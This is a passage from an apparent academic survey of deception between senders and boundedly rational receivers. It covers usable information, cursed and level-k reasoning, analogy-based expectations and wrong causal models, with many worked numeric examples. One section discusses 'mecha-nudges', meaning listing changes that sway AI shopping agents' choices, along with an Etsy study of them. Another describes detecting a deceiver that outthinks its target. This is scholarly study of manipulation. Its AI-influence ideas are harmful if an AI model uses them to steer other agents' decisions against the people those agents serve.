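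Other mistakes make Rayco harder to exploit. Suppose Sally wants the demanding job and can commit in advance to how often she will claim high ability when her ability is low.

| How Rayco updates | Most false claims she can make and still get the job, when her ability is low | Rayco's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule | 33% | 1.5 |
| Reads too much into the message (β = 2) | 58% | 1.13 |
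| Moves halfway from prior to posterior | 0% | 2 |

The conservative Rayco earns the most, because only complete honesty can persuade it. De Clippel and Zhang prove that if the distortions are reversible, no rule of this kind, including Bayes' rule, is better for the sender than another in every situation. They also find that a customer who is biased against a product can be better off because of that bias.

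*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) describes recent theory as having converged on this class of rules. But the class has a serious weakness as a model of limited computing power. De Clippel and Zhang show that a rule belongs to it only if the receiver's belief depends on how likely the message was in each state relative to the others, and not on how the sender words it. The borrower would thus respond the same way to "1.5% a month" and "19.6% a year", provided the lender used them in the same circumstances. The receiver also has to find the exact posterior, or act as if it had, before distorting it, so the manual with 50 switches would give it no trouble.

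Some of the updating rules that de Clippel and Zhang exclude are in some ways closer to how real readers update. One is correlation neglect, in which the receiver treats related pieces of evidence as independent. Suppose Rayco hears Sally's claim from two referees who are repeating what she told them. The second referee adds no evidence, so an ideal Rayco keeps its belief at 2/3. A Rayco that treats the referees as independent moves to 4/5, just as it would with β at 2. If Sally's ability is low, the repetition is deceptive by Sobel's test, because a single claim would have left Rayco with a more accurate belief.

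Another excluded reader draws a separate conclusion from each section of a report and averages them. This reader correctly stays at 2/3 when the second referee only repeats the first. But it would also stay at 2/3 if the two referees had judged Sally independently, which would justify 4/5.

### Predictive families and usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the rules a receiver can use to turn messages into predictions. They call the set of allowed rules the predictive family, V. A rule f gives each possible answer y a probability, written f[x](y) after message x and f[∅](y) without a message. The family must also let the receiver ignore the message, so the receiver can make any prediction available after one message after every other message too, or without a message.

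For any probability given to the right answer, the penalty is minus its logarithm. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, and more for lower probabilities. The receiver's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y) = min E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)] without the message,

H_V(Y | X) = min E[−log₂ f[X](Y)] with it.

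(Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that no single rule reaches.) Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If the family contains every possible rule, this is the ordinary mutual information between message and answer. It is never negative, because the receiver can ignore the message, and it is zero if the message is independent of the answer.

Suppose the borrower can only multiply a monthly rate by 12, compare the result with 19, and give one probability if it is higher and another if it is lower. Monthly rates of 1.4% and 1.5% become 16.8% and 18%, which are both below 19, so the borrower has to give the same probability for each. The best choice is 1/2, and the quote provides no usable information about which loan is more expensive. If the lenders instead quote annual rates of 18.2% and 19.6%, the same borrower can tell them apart perfectly and gets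 1 bit of usable information. An ideal receiver gets 1 bit either way.

Re-encoding a message can raise or lower its usable information, depending on whether the new form suits the receiver's rules. By contrast, no operation on a message can increase its ordinary mutual information, a result known as the data processing inequality. In an extreme case, encryption can leave the ordinary information intact while making almost none of it usable.

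Usable information is also practical to measure, by finding the rule in the family that best fits a set of examples. Xu and colleagues prove that this estimate becomes reliable as the number of examples grows, as long as the family is not too complex. Ordinary mutual information, by contrast, is known to be hard to estimate for complicated data.

### When the value for one message is negative

Usable information is an average over many messages, whereas a definition of deception usually has to judge one. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, use a pointwise version that Ethayarajh had introduced with other colleagues in 2022. If g is the best rule without messages and g′ is the best rule with them, the value of message x when the right answer is y is

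PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y) = log₂ (g′[x](y) / g[∅](y)).

This is negative exactly when g′[x](y) is smaller than g[∅](y), so a negative value means the message lowered the probability the receiver gives to the truth. The formula is the same as Artiga and Paternotte's measure of the information in a signal, but it uses a limited receiver's probabilities instead of exact ones. A negative value therefore marks a message as misleading relative to the prior.

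Even an unlimited family produces some negative values. When half-honest Sally falsely claims high ability, the probability of low ability falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the value is −0.58 bits. The value is 0.42 bits when she truthfully claims high ability and 1 bit when she admits low ability. Averaged over all applicants, the information is 0.31 bits.

Because of this benchmark, a message can have a positive value and still be deceptive by Sobel's test, as the 300-page report was. With only two states, a message is deceptive by that test if another available message would have had a higher pointwise value.

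### The best rule and the actual receiver

The rules g and g′ are the best in the family for a particular collection of messages and answers, and need not describe what any actual receiver believes. In the borrower's case, the best rule gives a probability of 1/2 after every monthly quote, so a quote of 1.5% has a pointwise value of zero and does not count as misleading. The borrower who is 95% sure that the loan is cheaper uses the same method of calculation but has never learned how unreliable it is. With that borrower's probabilities in the formula, the value is log₂(0.05/0.5), or −3.3 bits.

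Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, separate these shortfalls. They divide a receiver's extra penalty, compared with an ideal receiver who sees everything the sender sees, into three parts:

- information lost before it reaches the receiver;
- information that arrives but that no rule in the family can use;
- information that some rule in the family could use but the actual receiver does not.

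In their example, someone has to predict the second of two fair coin tosses. One receiver hears only about the first toss, another hears about both but can apply only rules that use the first, and a third could use both but always answers "1/2". All three lose exactly 1 bit. Usable information reflects only the first two kinds of loss. For the overconfident borrower, the three losses are 0, 1 and 1.2 bits, and the last makes the borrower worse off than someone who ignored the quote.

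A rule fitted to past outcomes can also reflect information about senders. Suppose cheap lenders always quote yearly rates and expensive ones always quote monthly rates. If the family includes rules that respond to the format, the best of them will treat any monthly quote as a sign of an expensive loan, without compounding anything. A suspicious borrower could reach the same conclusion by thinking about the lender's motives. A borrower who has no record of past loans and doesn't consider why the lender quoted a monthly rate would not reach it. The pointwise value of a message therefore depends on the other messages in the collection, and the same quote can have a different value in a different market.

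### Persuading machines on Etsy

Frey and Ethayarajh apply these measures to AI agents that shop or make recommendations for people. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the choices materially harder for humans. The designer of a web page picks a transformation τ of the page X to maximize

I_M(τ(X) → Y_M),

where M is the machine's predictive family and Y_M is the decision the designer wants the machine to make. A constraint limits how much human-usable information the page may lose.

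They call the problem without that constraint a bounded-receiver analogue of Bayesian persuasion. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable when a message can be any piece of text, but usable information can be estimated. They show that if both parties earn log₂ of the probability the receiver gives to Y_M, the page with the most usable information also gives the receiver the highest expected payoff it can achieve. This holds because H_M(Y_M) doesn't depend on the page, so maximizing usable information means minimizing H_M(Y_M | τ(X)), which is by definition the negative of the best average score available to the receiver.

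This result is narrow because the payoffs are the same for both parties, so they have no conflict of interest. The seller who passed off bad apples as good, by contrast, gained from the buyer's mistakes. The proposition therefore doesn't show when a sender would gain by misleading a limited receiver. The receiver's score also depends on predicting what the designer wants, which is different from having accurate beliefs about the product.

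Frey and Ethayarajh studied over six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. About 1.06 million date from before the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. GPT-5-mini, instructed to be very selective, read samples from before and after the release and either selected or passed over each listing. Frey and Ethayarajh balanced the samples so that half the decisions were selections. For each period, they then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict the decisions, once with the text of the listing and once without it. They calculated pointwise values for about 20,000 listings held out from training.

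The average rose from 0.645 bits before the release to 0.788 after it. A balanced yes-or-no decision contains at most 1 bit, so the rise of 0.143 bits was 40% of the largest possible increase. The increase appeared soon after the release, faded over the following year, and grew again from late 2024, when ChatGPT became able to search live listings.

AI-assisted writing does not seem to explain the rise. Rewriting older listings with GPT-5-mini raised the average by only 0.018 bits, and a commercial detector classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written. The rise also does not look like a general trend, since drug labels, which follow official templates, showed no detectable change. When another model, Gemma, made the decisions, the increase was large for clothing and electronics and close to zero for art and books.

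To check the effect on people, Frey and Ethayarajh showed each paid volunteer 20 listings, half from each period. The volunteers said whether each product appealed to them and estimated the chance that someone who had seen the listing could guess their answer. Among the 525 who passed a consistency check, the newer listings had 0.015 bits less human-usable information than the older ones (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.044 to 0.014). This result relies on people's own estimates of how predictable they are, and assumes that their choices were equally predictable without the listings in both periods.

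The study is observational, so it can't establish that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. It also doesn't measure deception, because Llama had to predict GPT-5-mini's decision rather than a fact about the product. A listing that reliably fooled the agent would score as highly as one that reliably informed it. Deleting the word "junk" from the 98 test listings that contained it lowered their average value by 0.64 bits, and GPT-5-mini had rejected most of those listings. To look for deception, one could replace the decision with a fact, such as whether the product matched its description, and search for listings with negative values. The probabilities would have to come from the shopping agent itself, since a fitted Llama model might not share its mistakes.

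## Receivers who reason too little about the sender's motives

A receiver can read a whole message, work out everything it implies and still misjudge why the sender sent it. The buyer who hears "at least six apples" and pays for 53 makes this mistake, which is a failure at the third of the receiver's four tasks. In some models of this failure, receivers never think about the sender's motives. In others, they do, but they stop reasoning one step too early or rely on the wrong statistics.

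### Credulous receivers and costly lies

Sobel defines the credulous receiver exactly. If T is a set of states and the message means "the state is in T", this receiver's belief is

μ(θ | T) = P(θ) / P(T) if θ is in T, and 0 otherwise.

The formula no longer contains the sender's strategy σ, so nothing the receiver knows about the sender can affect the receiver's belief. A lie leads this receiver to assign probability zero to the true state, a vague truth leaves some false states with positive probability, and only the exact truth makes the receiver certain of the true state.

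Kartik and colleagues' stock analyst faces a market in which a fraction α of investors is credulous, and exaggerates by b/α. Sobel notes that the model has another interpretation, in which every investor is ideal and the analyst finds lying costly. Suppose the analyst loses (r − x − b)² when the market responds to a stock worth x with the value r, and also loses k(m − x)² for announcing m. In equilibrium the analyst announces

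m = x + b/k,

because at that point a slightly bigger exaggeration would cost as much as it gained.

If b is 5 and k is 1/4, the analyst announces 120 for a stock worth 100. An analyst with no dislike of lying would announce the same figure if a quarter of investors were credulous. In the costly-lying version, every investor subtracts 20 and gets the true value, so the lie deceives nobody, while in the other version it deceives the credulous quarter. The stock's value and the announcement are the same in both versions, so we cannot tell from them alone whether the analyst deceived anyone.

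### Lying about intentions

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, studies lies about what the sender is going to do. His example is D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais and attacked Normandy. Crawford (2001), an earlier set of slides with the same title, gives the payoffs, with the Allies' first:

| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | a, −a | 0, 0 |
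| Allies attack Normandy | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Here a is greater than 1, because an unexpected attack would be easier at Calais. Before anyone moves, the Allies send a message naming one of the two places, and sending it doesn't change the payoffs. In the standard equilibrium, the Germans ignore the message and both sides choose at random. If a is 1.4, the Allies attack Calais 42% of the time and gain 0.58 on average. The message doesn't change anyone's beliefs, so there is no deception.

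Crawford then fills each role from a population in which some players follow fixed rules. He builds these rules up step by step, starting with a sender who tells the truth and a credulous receiver who believes it. A wily sender lies to the credulous receiver, a sceptical receiver assumes the opposite of what that liar says, and so on. However many steps he adds, each fixed-rule sender either tells the truth or lies, and each fixed-rule receiver either believes the message or assumes the opposite. All these senders attack Calais, so the truth-tellers announce Calais and the liars announce Normandy.

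The remaining players are sophisticated. They know how common each type is and choose the best response. A sophisticated sender can't fool a sophisticated receiver in equilibrium, and so picks the message that fools the larger group of simple receivers. Suppose 45% of receivers are believers, 15% are inverters and 40% are sophisticated. The sender has two plans to consider:

- Announce Normandy and attack Calais. Only the believers defend the wrong place, so this earns 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63.
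- Announce Calais and attack Normandy. The believers defend Calais, and so do the sophisticated receivers, so this earns 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85.

The second plan is the historical one. The sophisticated receivers defend Calais because they would lose more from a surprise attack there. If 20% of senders are sophisticated, 20% are truth-tellers and 60% are liars, half of the senders who announce Calais attack there. The receivers' average loss is then 0.5 if they defend Calais and 0.7 if they defend Normandy.

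Suppose a sender announces Calais but will attack Normandy. By Sobel's test, the message deceives the believers, who would have expected the attack on Normandy if the sender had announced it. It doesn't deceive the inverters, who hear "Calais" and correctly expect Normandy. It also doesn't deceive the sophisticated receivers, even though they defend the wrong place. They give Normandy a probability of 1/2 after hearing "Calais", but would have given it zero after hearing "Normandy", because in equilibrium only liars who will attack Calais announce Normandy.

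Crawford works out when the feint at Calais is the only equilibrium. If believers are three times as common as inverters, and liars three times as common as truth-tellers, believers must make up less than 58% of receivers and sophisticated players less than 26% of senders. With more believers, feinting at Normandy and attacking Calais works better. If sophisticated players are common in both roles, they choose at random, and every type does as well as it would in the standard equilibrium. He suggests that sophisticated types would spread until they reached this point. Simple types would then no longer be at a disadvantage, so they could survive.

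### Lumping different occasions together

Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, object that in Crawford's model the players who draw inferences always understand the sender's strategy, while the players who get fooled just follow a rule. They wanted a receiver who draws inferences but gets them wrong. Their receiver knows how a sender behaves on average across several kinds of occasion, and assumes that the sender behaves that way on each of them. They connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by someone's character and overlook the situation.

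In one of their examples, honest people always look you in the eye, and manipulative people do so only when they want something from you. Suppose half of all people are manipulative, and they want something at one meeting in five. Over all meetings, someone who looks you in the eye is honest with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 83%. But at the meetings where manipulative people want something, everyone looks you in the eye, so the correct probability is 50%. A person who remembers only the overall statistic is too trusting at those meetings, when trust is dangerous. This receiver averages over different occasions, much as McWhirter's averages over different senders.

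Their main example is a game that a sender and a receiver play twice. The sender chooses Up or Down and the receiver chooses Left or Right, with these payoffs (the sender's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 5, −5 | 3, −3 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 7, −7 |

The working paper gives the sender a third option, which no sender uses in equilibrium. In the standard analysis, the sender plays Up with probability 7/9 in each round, and the receiver plays Left with probability 4/9. The sender earns about 7.8 over the two rounds. The sender's first move does not help predict the second, so the sender gains nothing by misleading the receiver.

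Now suppose that half of all senders are rational and half are coarse, meaning that they know only how often the receiver plays Left over the two rounds together. The receiver can tell the two types' records apart but also lumps the rounds together. Ettinger and Jehiel find the following equilibrium:

1. Both types of sender play Up in the first round. In the second, the coarse sender plays Up again and the rational one switches to Down.
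2. The receiver has learned that coarse senders always play Up and that rational ones play it half the time. Both figures are correct averages.
3. After seeing Up in the first round, the receiver applies Bayes' rule to these figures. The probability that the sender is coarse comes to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3. It should be 1/2, because both types always start with Up.
4. The receiver therefore expects Up in the second round with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. Playing Right then seems to cost 3.67 on average and playing Left 4.17, so the receiver plays Right.
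5. The rational sender plays Down and earns 7.

Over both rounds, the rational sender earns 12, the coarse sender earns 8 and the receiver loses 10 on average. An ideal receiver facing these senders would keep its belief at 1/2 after the first round and play Left in the second, and the rational sender would earn 3 in total from the trick.

When the rational sender plays Up in the first round, Sobel classifies the move as strongly deceptive and damaging, because Down would have revealed the sender's type. The classification is the same if the benchmark is the prior, because the receiver's probability for the true type falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The move also meets Kartik and colleagues' requirement that the receiver hold a false belief, which an ideal receiver never does in equilibrium.

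Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, gives the general definition. The receiver sorts the situations in which others act into groups, which he calls analogy classes. If P(c) is the probability that play reaches situation c, and σ(c) is the behaviour there, the receiver expects the same behaviour throughout a class, namely

β = Σ P(c) σ(c) / Σ P(c),

where both sums run over the situations in the class. Common situations therefore dominate what the receiver expects in rare ones. In the two-round game the rounds are equally common, which is why the receiver expects a rational sender to play Up half the time.

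The weak point is the choice of classes. If the receiver put the two rounds in separate classes, the trick would fail. Jehiel says nearly all applications so far take the classes as given. He offers several reasons why people might group situations together, such as having access only to summary statistics, and suggests that a next step is to explain the classes within the theory.

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) provides some experimental support for the idea. Some senders in the experiment had a motive to mislead receivers in one especially important period. About a quarter of the time, these senders told the truth until that period and then lied. This tactic earned more than the other observed tactics, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not on their guard. The standard equilibrium doesn't predict this pattern, but the analogy-based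 one can account for it if three-quarters of the subjects reason coarsely.

### Cursed equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium, introduced by the economists Eyster and Rabin, covers games that people play only once. As Ettinger and Jehiel describe it, players do not fully take into account how other people's actions depend on what those people know. One can write this as a change to the sender's strategy σ. The receiver thinks that in state θ the sender sends message m with probability

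(1 − χ) σ(m | θ) + χ σ̄(m),

where σ̄(m) is the average probability of the message over all states, and χ lies between 0 and 1. Putting this into Bayes' rule gives the belief

(1 − χ) μ(θ | m) + χ P(θ).

A cursed receiver moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior, like de Clippel and Zhang's conservative receiver. At χ = 1, the receiver learns nothing from the message, as if all the sender's states were in a single analogy class.

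To see what this does to unravelling, take Grossman's boxes of up to 100 apples, and suppose that buyers accept whatever a label proves but are cursed about missing labels. If sellers with fewer than t apples leave the label off, buyers ought to expect t/2 apples in an unlabelled box. They actually expect (1 − χ)t/2 + 50χ. A seller with exactly t apples must do equally well with or without a label, so

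t = 100χ / (1 + χ).

This threshold is the same as the one for Hirshleifer and colleagues' audience, with χ in place of γ, so at χ = 1/2 unravelling again stops at 33 apples. Here, though, every buyer makes the same mistake, expecting 33 apples in unlabelled boxes that hold 17 on average. Even when χ is 1, half the sellers use labels, because they have more apples than buyers would assume without one.

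The same bias protected the conservative Rayco from Sally's false claims, but it costs the apple buyers money because they give too little weight to silence, which is strong evidence against the seller.

### Level-k reasoning

In level-k reasoning, people think through a fixed number of steps and then stop. Crawford's chain of truth-tellers, believers, liars and inverters is an example. One has to choose a starting point, and for the apples a natural one is a buyer who sees no significance in a missing label and expects 50 apples. Sellers who anticipate this leave the label off if they have fewer than 50. A buyer who thinks one step further anticipates those sellers and expects 25, and the reasoning continues:

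| Steps the buyer takes | Apples the buyer expects in an unlabelled box | Sellers who know this and stay silent | True average in their boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Those with fewer than 50 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | Those with fewer than 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | Those with fewer than 12.5 | 6.25 |

These steps follow the unravelling argument, except that the buyer stops partway. A seller who thinks one step further than the buyer can always profit from silence, although the profit shrinks with each step. A buyer can also think too far ahead of the sellers. If sellers expect buyers to take no steps and the buyer takes two, the buyer expects 12.5 apples in boxes that hold 25 on average.

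A seller's silence about having 20 apples, when the buyer is one-step or half-cursed, is deceptive by Sobel's test but not if the benchmark is the prior. The same is true with Hirshleifer and colleagues' audience.

In the apple market, each additional step of reasoning brings the buyer closer to the ideal receiver's conclusion that an unlabelled box is empty. In Crawford's game, additional steps make receivers with fixed rules alternate between believing the message and inverting it, so there is no reason to expect a receiver who takes three steps to do better than one who takes two.

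### Assuming that the sender knows too much

A receiver can also err by assuming the sender knows something that only the receiver knows. The economist Kristóf Madarász calls this projection bias, and Sobel discusses one of his examples. Suppose a project is equally likely to be sound or failing, and a manager who knows which it is reports to an investor. The investor can audit the report at a cost the manager doesn't know. The manager gains from reporting that the project is sound but faces a penalty if an audit exposes a false report. In equilibrium, the manager is honest about sound projects and sometimes lies about failing ones.

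Suppose the gain is 1, the penalty is 2, and the audit cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.4. The investor loses the squared error of their estimate plus the cost of any audit. An unbiased investor audits "sound" reports when the cost is below 0.2, which is half the time. The manager then expects to gain nothing from lying, and reports 38% of failing projects as "sound".

A biased investor thinks there is some chance, say 1/2, that the manager knows the audit cost. If the cost is fairly low, the investor thinks a manager who knew it wouldn't dare to lie, and so audits too little. If the cost is rather high, the investor expects more lies than there are and may audit too much. With these numbers, the under-auditing has the larger effect. If managers still lied about 38% of failing projects, biased investors would audit only 47% of the time, so managers lie more, and the lying rate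 settles at about 48%.

The same lies count as deceptive with or without the bias. A false "sound" is deceptive in both cases, because an honest "failing" would have left the investor in no doubt. Sobel concludes that the bias changes how often the sender deceives and how much there is to gain from it.

### Shallow reasoners who notice that something is wrong

*ℵ-IPOMDP*, published in 2026, considers what a receiver can do about a sender who reasons more deeply than the receiver can represent. Under its definition, a sender deceives a receiver when the sender expects to gain, the receiver finds a false account of the sender at least as likely as the true one, the receiver acts worse as a result, and the sender reasons more deeply than the receiver. The last condition makes a bounded receiver part of the definition. Rayco is a victim in equilibrium under Sobel's definition, but it could not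 be one under this definition because it understands Sally's strategy perfectly.

The main test is a simulated bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, the sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver assumes that the sender is either a person who simply wants to keep a certain amount or a machine that makes random offers. Refusing can push the person to offer more, but refusing the machine gains nothing, so the receiver accepts any offer if it thinks the sender is the machine.

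A sender that reasons more deeply exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the self-interested senders in the receiver's model would rarely make, and then drops to low ones. Bayes' rule doesn't correct the receiver's mistake, because a random sender makes each of the 11 possible offers with probability 1/11, so a long run of low offers is exactly as likely as any other sequence of the same length. The receiver keeps believing that the sender is random and accepting its offers.

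The proposed remedy adds two checks to the receiver's Bayesian reasoning:

- Do the offers look typical of any sender the receiver can imagine? One version compresses the sequence with the file-compression program gzip and compares the result with 200 simulated sequences. A run of identical low offers compresses too well to look random.
- Is the receiver's total income within the range it would expect from that kind of sender?

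If no sender the receiver can imagine passes both checks, the receiver refuses every later offer. It only has to notice that its model has failed and doesn't need to understand the trick. The sender, who reasons more deeply, knows about the checks and the threat of refusal, so it has to vary its offers and leave the receiver a more normal income. In the simulations, this narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

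At strict settings, the checks also often lead the receiver to mistake a truly random sender for a deceiver and lose income by refusing its offers. Strictness can reduce the receiver's reward even against a deceptive sender. With one such sender, some settings cut the reward by more than half, because the sender satisfied the checks only until they made further offers unprofitable, then let the receiver break off the game. The receiver in these tests also knew every simple type of sender it might meet. If it didn't, it could mistake an honest sender of an unfamiliar type for a deceiver too.

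### A reader with three limits

Madhyastha (2026), in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, combines a limit on reasoning about motives with two others. The starting point is rational speech act theory, in which a listener interprets words by asking why a speaker would have chosen them. The "bounded pragmatic listener" reads a claim u and judges whether it is true (w = 1) or false (w = 0) by the rule

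belief in w ∝ Ŝ(u | w) × P̃(w).

Ŝ is an estimate of how likely a speaker would be to make the claim in each case, and P̃ is a simplified prior. The three limits are:

- **Depth, k.** At k = 0 the reader takes the claim at face value. At k = 1 the reader asks why someone would say it, and at k = 2 also what the speaker wants people to believe about what others think.
- **Prior, β.** The reader blurs its prior towards 50–50, more so when β is small or the source has little credibility.
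- **Sample, N.** The reader estimates Ŝ from N remembered examples, which tend to be emotional, recent or often repeated ones.

Madhyastha tested simulated readers on 5,000 claims from each of two collections of fact-checked claims. A statistical model used the readers' beliefs to predict which claims were true. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on LIAR, a set of political statements, and 0.84 on MultiFC, which covers many fact-checking sites. The LIAR score may be too high, because the simulated readers drew their priors from the speakers' past records, which partly revealed the answers. A simple comparison model scored 1 on LIAR for the same reason. On MultiFC, which didn't have this problem, the simple model scored 0.88, higher than the model that used the readers' beliefs.

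Of the three limits, only the one on the prior made much difference overall. Varying the depth or the sample size changed the correlation between belief and truth by at most 0.002. But 92% of the LIAR claims are plain assertions, which give a deeper reader little to reason about. Madhyastha therefore looked separately at claims that report what someone else said or believes. The error below is the average distance between a reader's probability and the truth, so a reader who always answered 1/2 would score 0.5.

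| Reader's depth | Error on 4,573 plain claims | Error on 427 attributed claims |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| k = 1 | 0.408 | 0.510 |
| k = 2 | 0.440 | 0.340 |

The reader with partial awareness did worst on attributed claims. According to Madhyastha, this is because the reader notices that, say, a senator has vouched for a claim and counts this in its favour, but doesn't ask whether the senator has a reason to mislead. He concludes that teaching people to notice who said something, without teaching them to question motives, could make them more vulnerable to disinformation.

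The evidence for this is thin. No people took part, and Madhyastha describes the paper as work in progress. The conclusion depends on differences between readers, but his significance tests only compare each reader's errors on the two kinds of claim. The readers may also differ in more than depth. Under the model's rule, readers with k = 1 and k = 2 should treat plain claims alike, but their errors on those claims are 0.408 and 0.440. The paper also originally predicted a different result, that the deepest readers would be the most vulnerable to claims about what "everyone knows".

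Crawford's game shows more clearly that partial awareness can do harm. Believers do not think about the sender's motives, and inverters think about them for one step. When 60% of senders are liars and 20% are truth-tellers, believers lose 1.04 on average and inverters lose 0.28. If those two shares are swapped and nothing else changes, the sophisticated sender still feints at Calais, but believers lose 0.48 and inverters lose 0.84, because inverters misread three times as many honest messages.

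## Receivers with a wrong causal model

A receiver can get only correct statistics, have no reason to distrust the sender, and still choose badly because it is wrong about what causes what. Ran Spiegler developed the main formal account of this mistake. In *Bayesian Networks and Boundedly Rational Expectations* (Spiegler, 2014), a decision maker has a causal graph in mind and fits it to accurate long-run statistics.

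### Fitting true statistics to a wrong graph

Write p for the true probabilities of the variables x₁, …, xₙ, and R(i) for the variables with arrows into xᵢ in the receiver's graph. The receiver believes

p_R(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | x_R(1)) × … × p(xₙ | x_R(n)).

The receiver knows the correct probability of each variable given its supposed causes, and multiplies these probabilities to form a belief about all the variables together. If the receiver's causal graph links every pair of variables, this is the ordinary chain rule of probability and the belief is correct. If the graph has no arrows, the receiver treats all the variables as independent. Graphs in between may distort some correlations and preserve others.

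More data doesn't correct the error. *On the Behavioral Consequences of Reverse Causality* (2021) explains that someone who keeps learning by Bayes' rule within the wrong causal graph ends up with exactly this belief. It is less clear how well the account describes real people. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) reports a test by Ambuehl and Huang, which found that causal graphs explain some of the variation in people's beliefs but leave a substantial part unexplained.

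### A hidden cause

Suppose half of all people are careful about their health (C = 1) and half are careless (C = 0). Careful people all take a vitamin pill (A = 1) and stay well (Y = 1). Careless people don't take it and fall ill. The pill has no effect on health. Its seller truthfully reports that everyone who takes the pill stays well and everyone else falls ill, but doesn't mention C.

A buyer who assumes that A causes Y believes p(A) × p(Y | A), which is the true distribution of A and Y. If this buyer learns that a stranger takes the pill, the buyer correctly predicts that the stranger will stay well.

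The trouble starts when the buyer considers taking the pill, which is an intervention on A. Nothing points into A in the buyer's graph, so the buyer takes the effect to be

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 1 − 0 = 1.

Giving someone the pill doesn't make them careful. A person picked at random stays well with probability 1/2 whether or not they are given the pill, so its true effect is zero.

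Spiegler (2023), in *Behavioral Causal Inference*, studies this structure and describes the mistake as a failure to control for C. Someone with data on C would compare people who take the pill with people who don't, separately among the careful and the careless, and average the results:

Σ P(c) [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, c) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, c)] = 0.

(This needs a few careful people who skip the pill and a few careless ones who take it.) Controlling for more variables isn't always safer. Spiegler cites an example by Cinelli and colleagues in which the raw comparison correctly shows no effect, but adjusting for an extra variable makes one appear where there is none.

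### Whether the report is deceptive

One can apply the published definitions of deception to the seller's report in Spiegler's paper, although the paper is not about deception. Whether the report counts as deceptive depends on which facts the receiver's beliefs are supposed to cover.

If the state is the health of a stranger whose pill-taking the buyer can observe, the report leaves the buyer with a perfectly accurate belief, so it is not deceptive either by Sobel's test or relative to the prior. If the state also includes whether the pill works, the report has made the buyer certain of something false. It is then deceptive by Sobel's test if the buyer would have known how to use separate figures for careful and careless people, because the seller could have revealed the truth by publishing them. But if the buyer would have credited the pill whatever the seller said, the report is not deceptive.

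Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of belief misalignment has the same dependence, since it covers only the facts someone has listed. The behavioural test of belief, from the definition for structural causal games, detects the error if it is applied to the right proposition, in this case that the pill works. The buyer takes the pill, as they would if they knew it worked, and would not take it if they knew it didn't.

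An agent's choices can in principle reveal its whole causal graph, not just one belief. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) aims to identify an agent's causal model from its behaviour. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes one result of this kind, which requires that the observer know the agent's preferences and that the agent's choices be random in a particular way. Even then, the observer can't always identify a single graph.

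### When receivers act on the error

If people start taking the pill because of the report, the statistics change. To put numbers on Spiegler's model, suppose that good health is worth 1, that careful people like taking pills, and that careless people dislike it, which lowers their payoff by 0.6. After the first report, a careless person expects to gain 1 and lose 0.6 by taking the pill, so they take it, but they fall ill anyway. As more careless people do this, the health statistics for pill-takers get worse.

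The process settles when two-thirds of careless people take the pill. Then 60% of those who take it are well, and nobody else is. The pill's apparent effect is 0.6, which equals its cost, so careless people are indifferent to taking it. The average loss over the whole population is 0.2. Buyers still credit the pill with an effect it doesn't have, even though the seller's updated figures are true.

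Spiegler proves that in a case like this the average loss can't exceed the product of the two groups' shares, here 1/4, however large the cost. This bound holds only if receivers differ, roughly, in how many variables they control for. If some control for one set of variables and others for a different set, the losses can be much larger.

People's own choices can even eliminate the error. Suppose everyone dislikes the pill equally. Pill-taking can then vary with carefulness only if some people use data on carefulness when they decide. But those people control for carefulness, find that the pill does nothing, and stop taking it. That leaves no correlation to mislead anyone else. Spiegler remarks that one can also read his worst cases as the work of a sender who chooses which statistics the receiver sees.

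### Wrong forecasts that are right on average

The pill buyer forecasts correctly and errs only in choosing an action. With three or more variables, a wrong causal graph can make the forecasts inaccurate too.

In Spiegler's example, a government chooses between austerity and expansion. Growth is high half the time under either policy, and public debt is high only when expansion coincides with low growth. The government mistakenly thinks that debt causes low growth, rather than the reverse, so its causal graph runs from spending to debt to growth.

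Suppose the government expands spending half the time. High debt then always accompanies low growth, and when debt is low, growth is high two-thirds of the time. Both figures are correct. Expansion leads to high debt half the time, so the government puts the chance of high growth after expansion at 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Austerity never leads to high debt, so the government puts the chance of high growth after austerity at 2/3. The true figure is 1/2 in both cases. An onlooker who used the same graph only to forecast growth from spending would also get it wrong, so detecting this error doesn't require asking about interventions.

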